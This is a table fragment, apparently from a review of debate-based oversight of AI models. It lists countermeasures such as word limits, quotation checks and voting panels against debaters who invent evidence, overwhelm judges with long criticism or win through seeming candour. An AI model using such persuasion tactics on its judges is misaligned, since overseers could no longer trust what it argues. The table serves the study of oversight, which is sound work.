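| Disagreement resolution | Advisers gain by winning | 62% accuracy, against 49% for debate (Jiang and colleagues) | Models | Advisers may agree on a wrong answer |
| Word limits | Long criticism sways the judge | Kept accuracy from collapsing in 2026 training runs | Model | Too little room to explain a subtle error |
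| Quotation checks | Speaker invents evidence | Part of successful debates in 2023 and 2024 | People and models | Genuine quotations can still mislead |
| Panels that vote | One judge misses an objection | 65% accuracy for weighted votes after debates, but no clear gain with models (Carro and colleagues) | People and models | Members may share a blind spot |
| Exposing the tactic | Speaker gains credit for seeming candid | Removed the benefit of stealing thunder in mock trials | People | Honest speakers may lose credit too |
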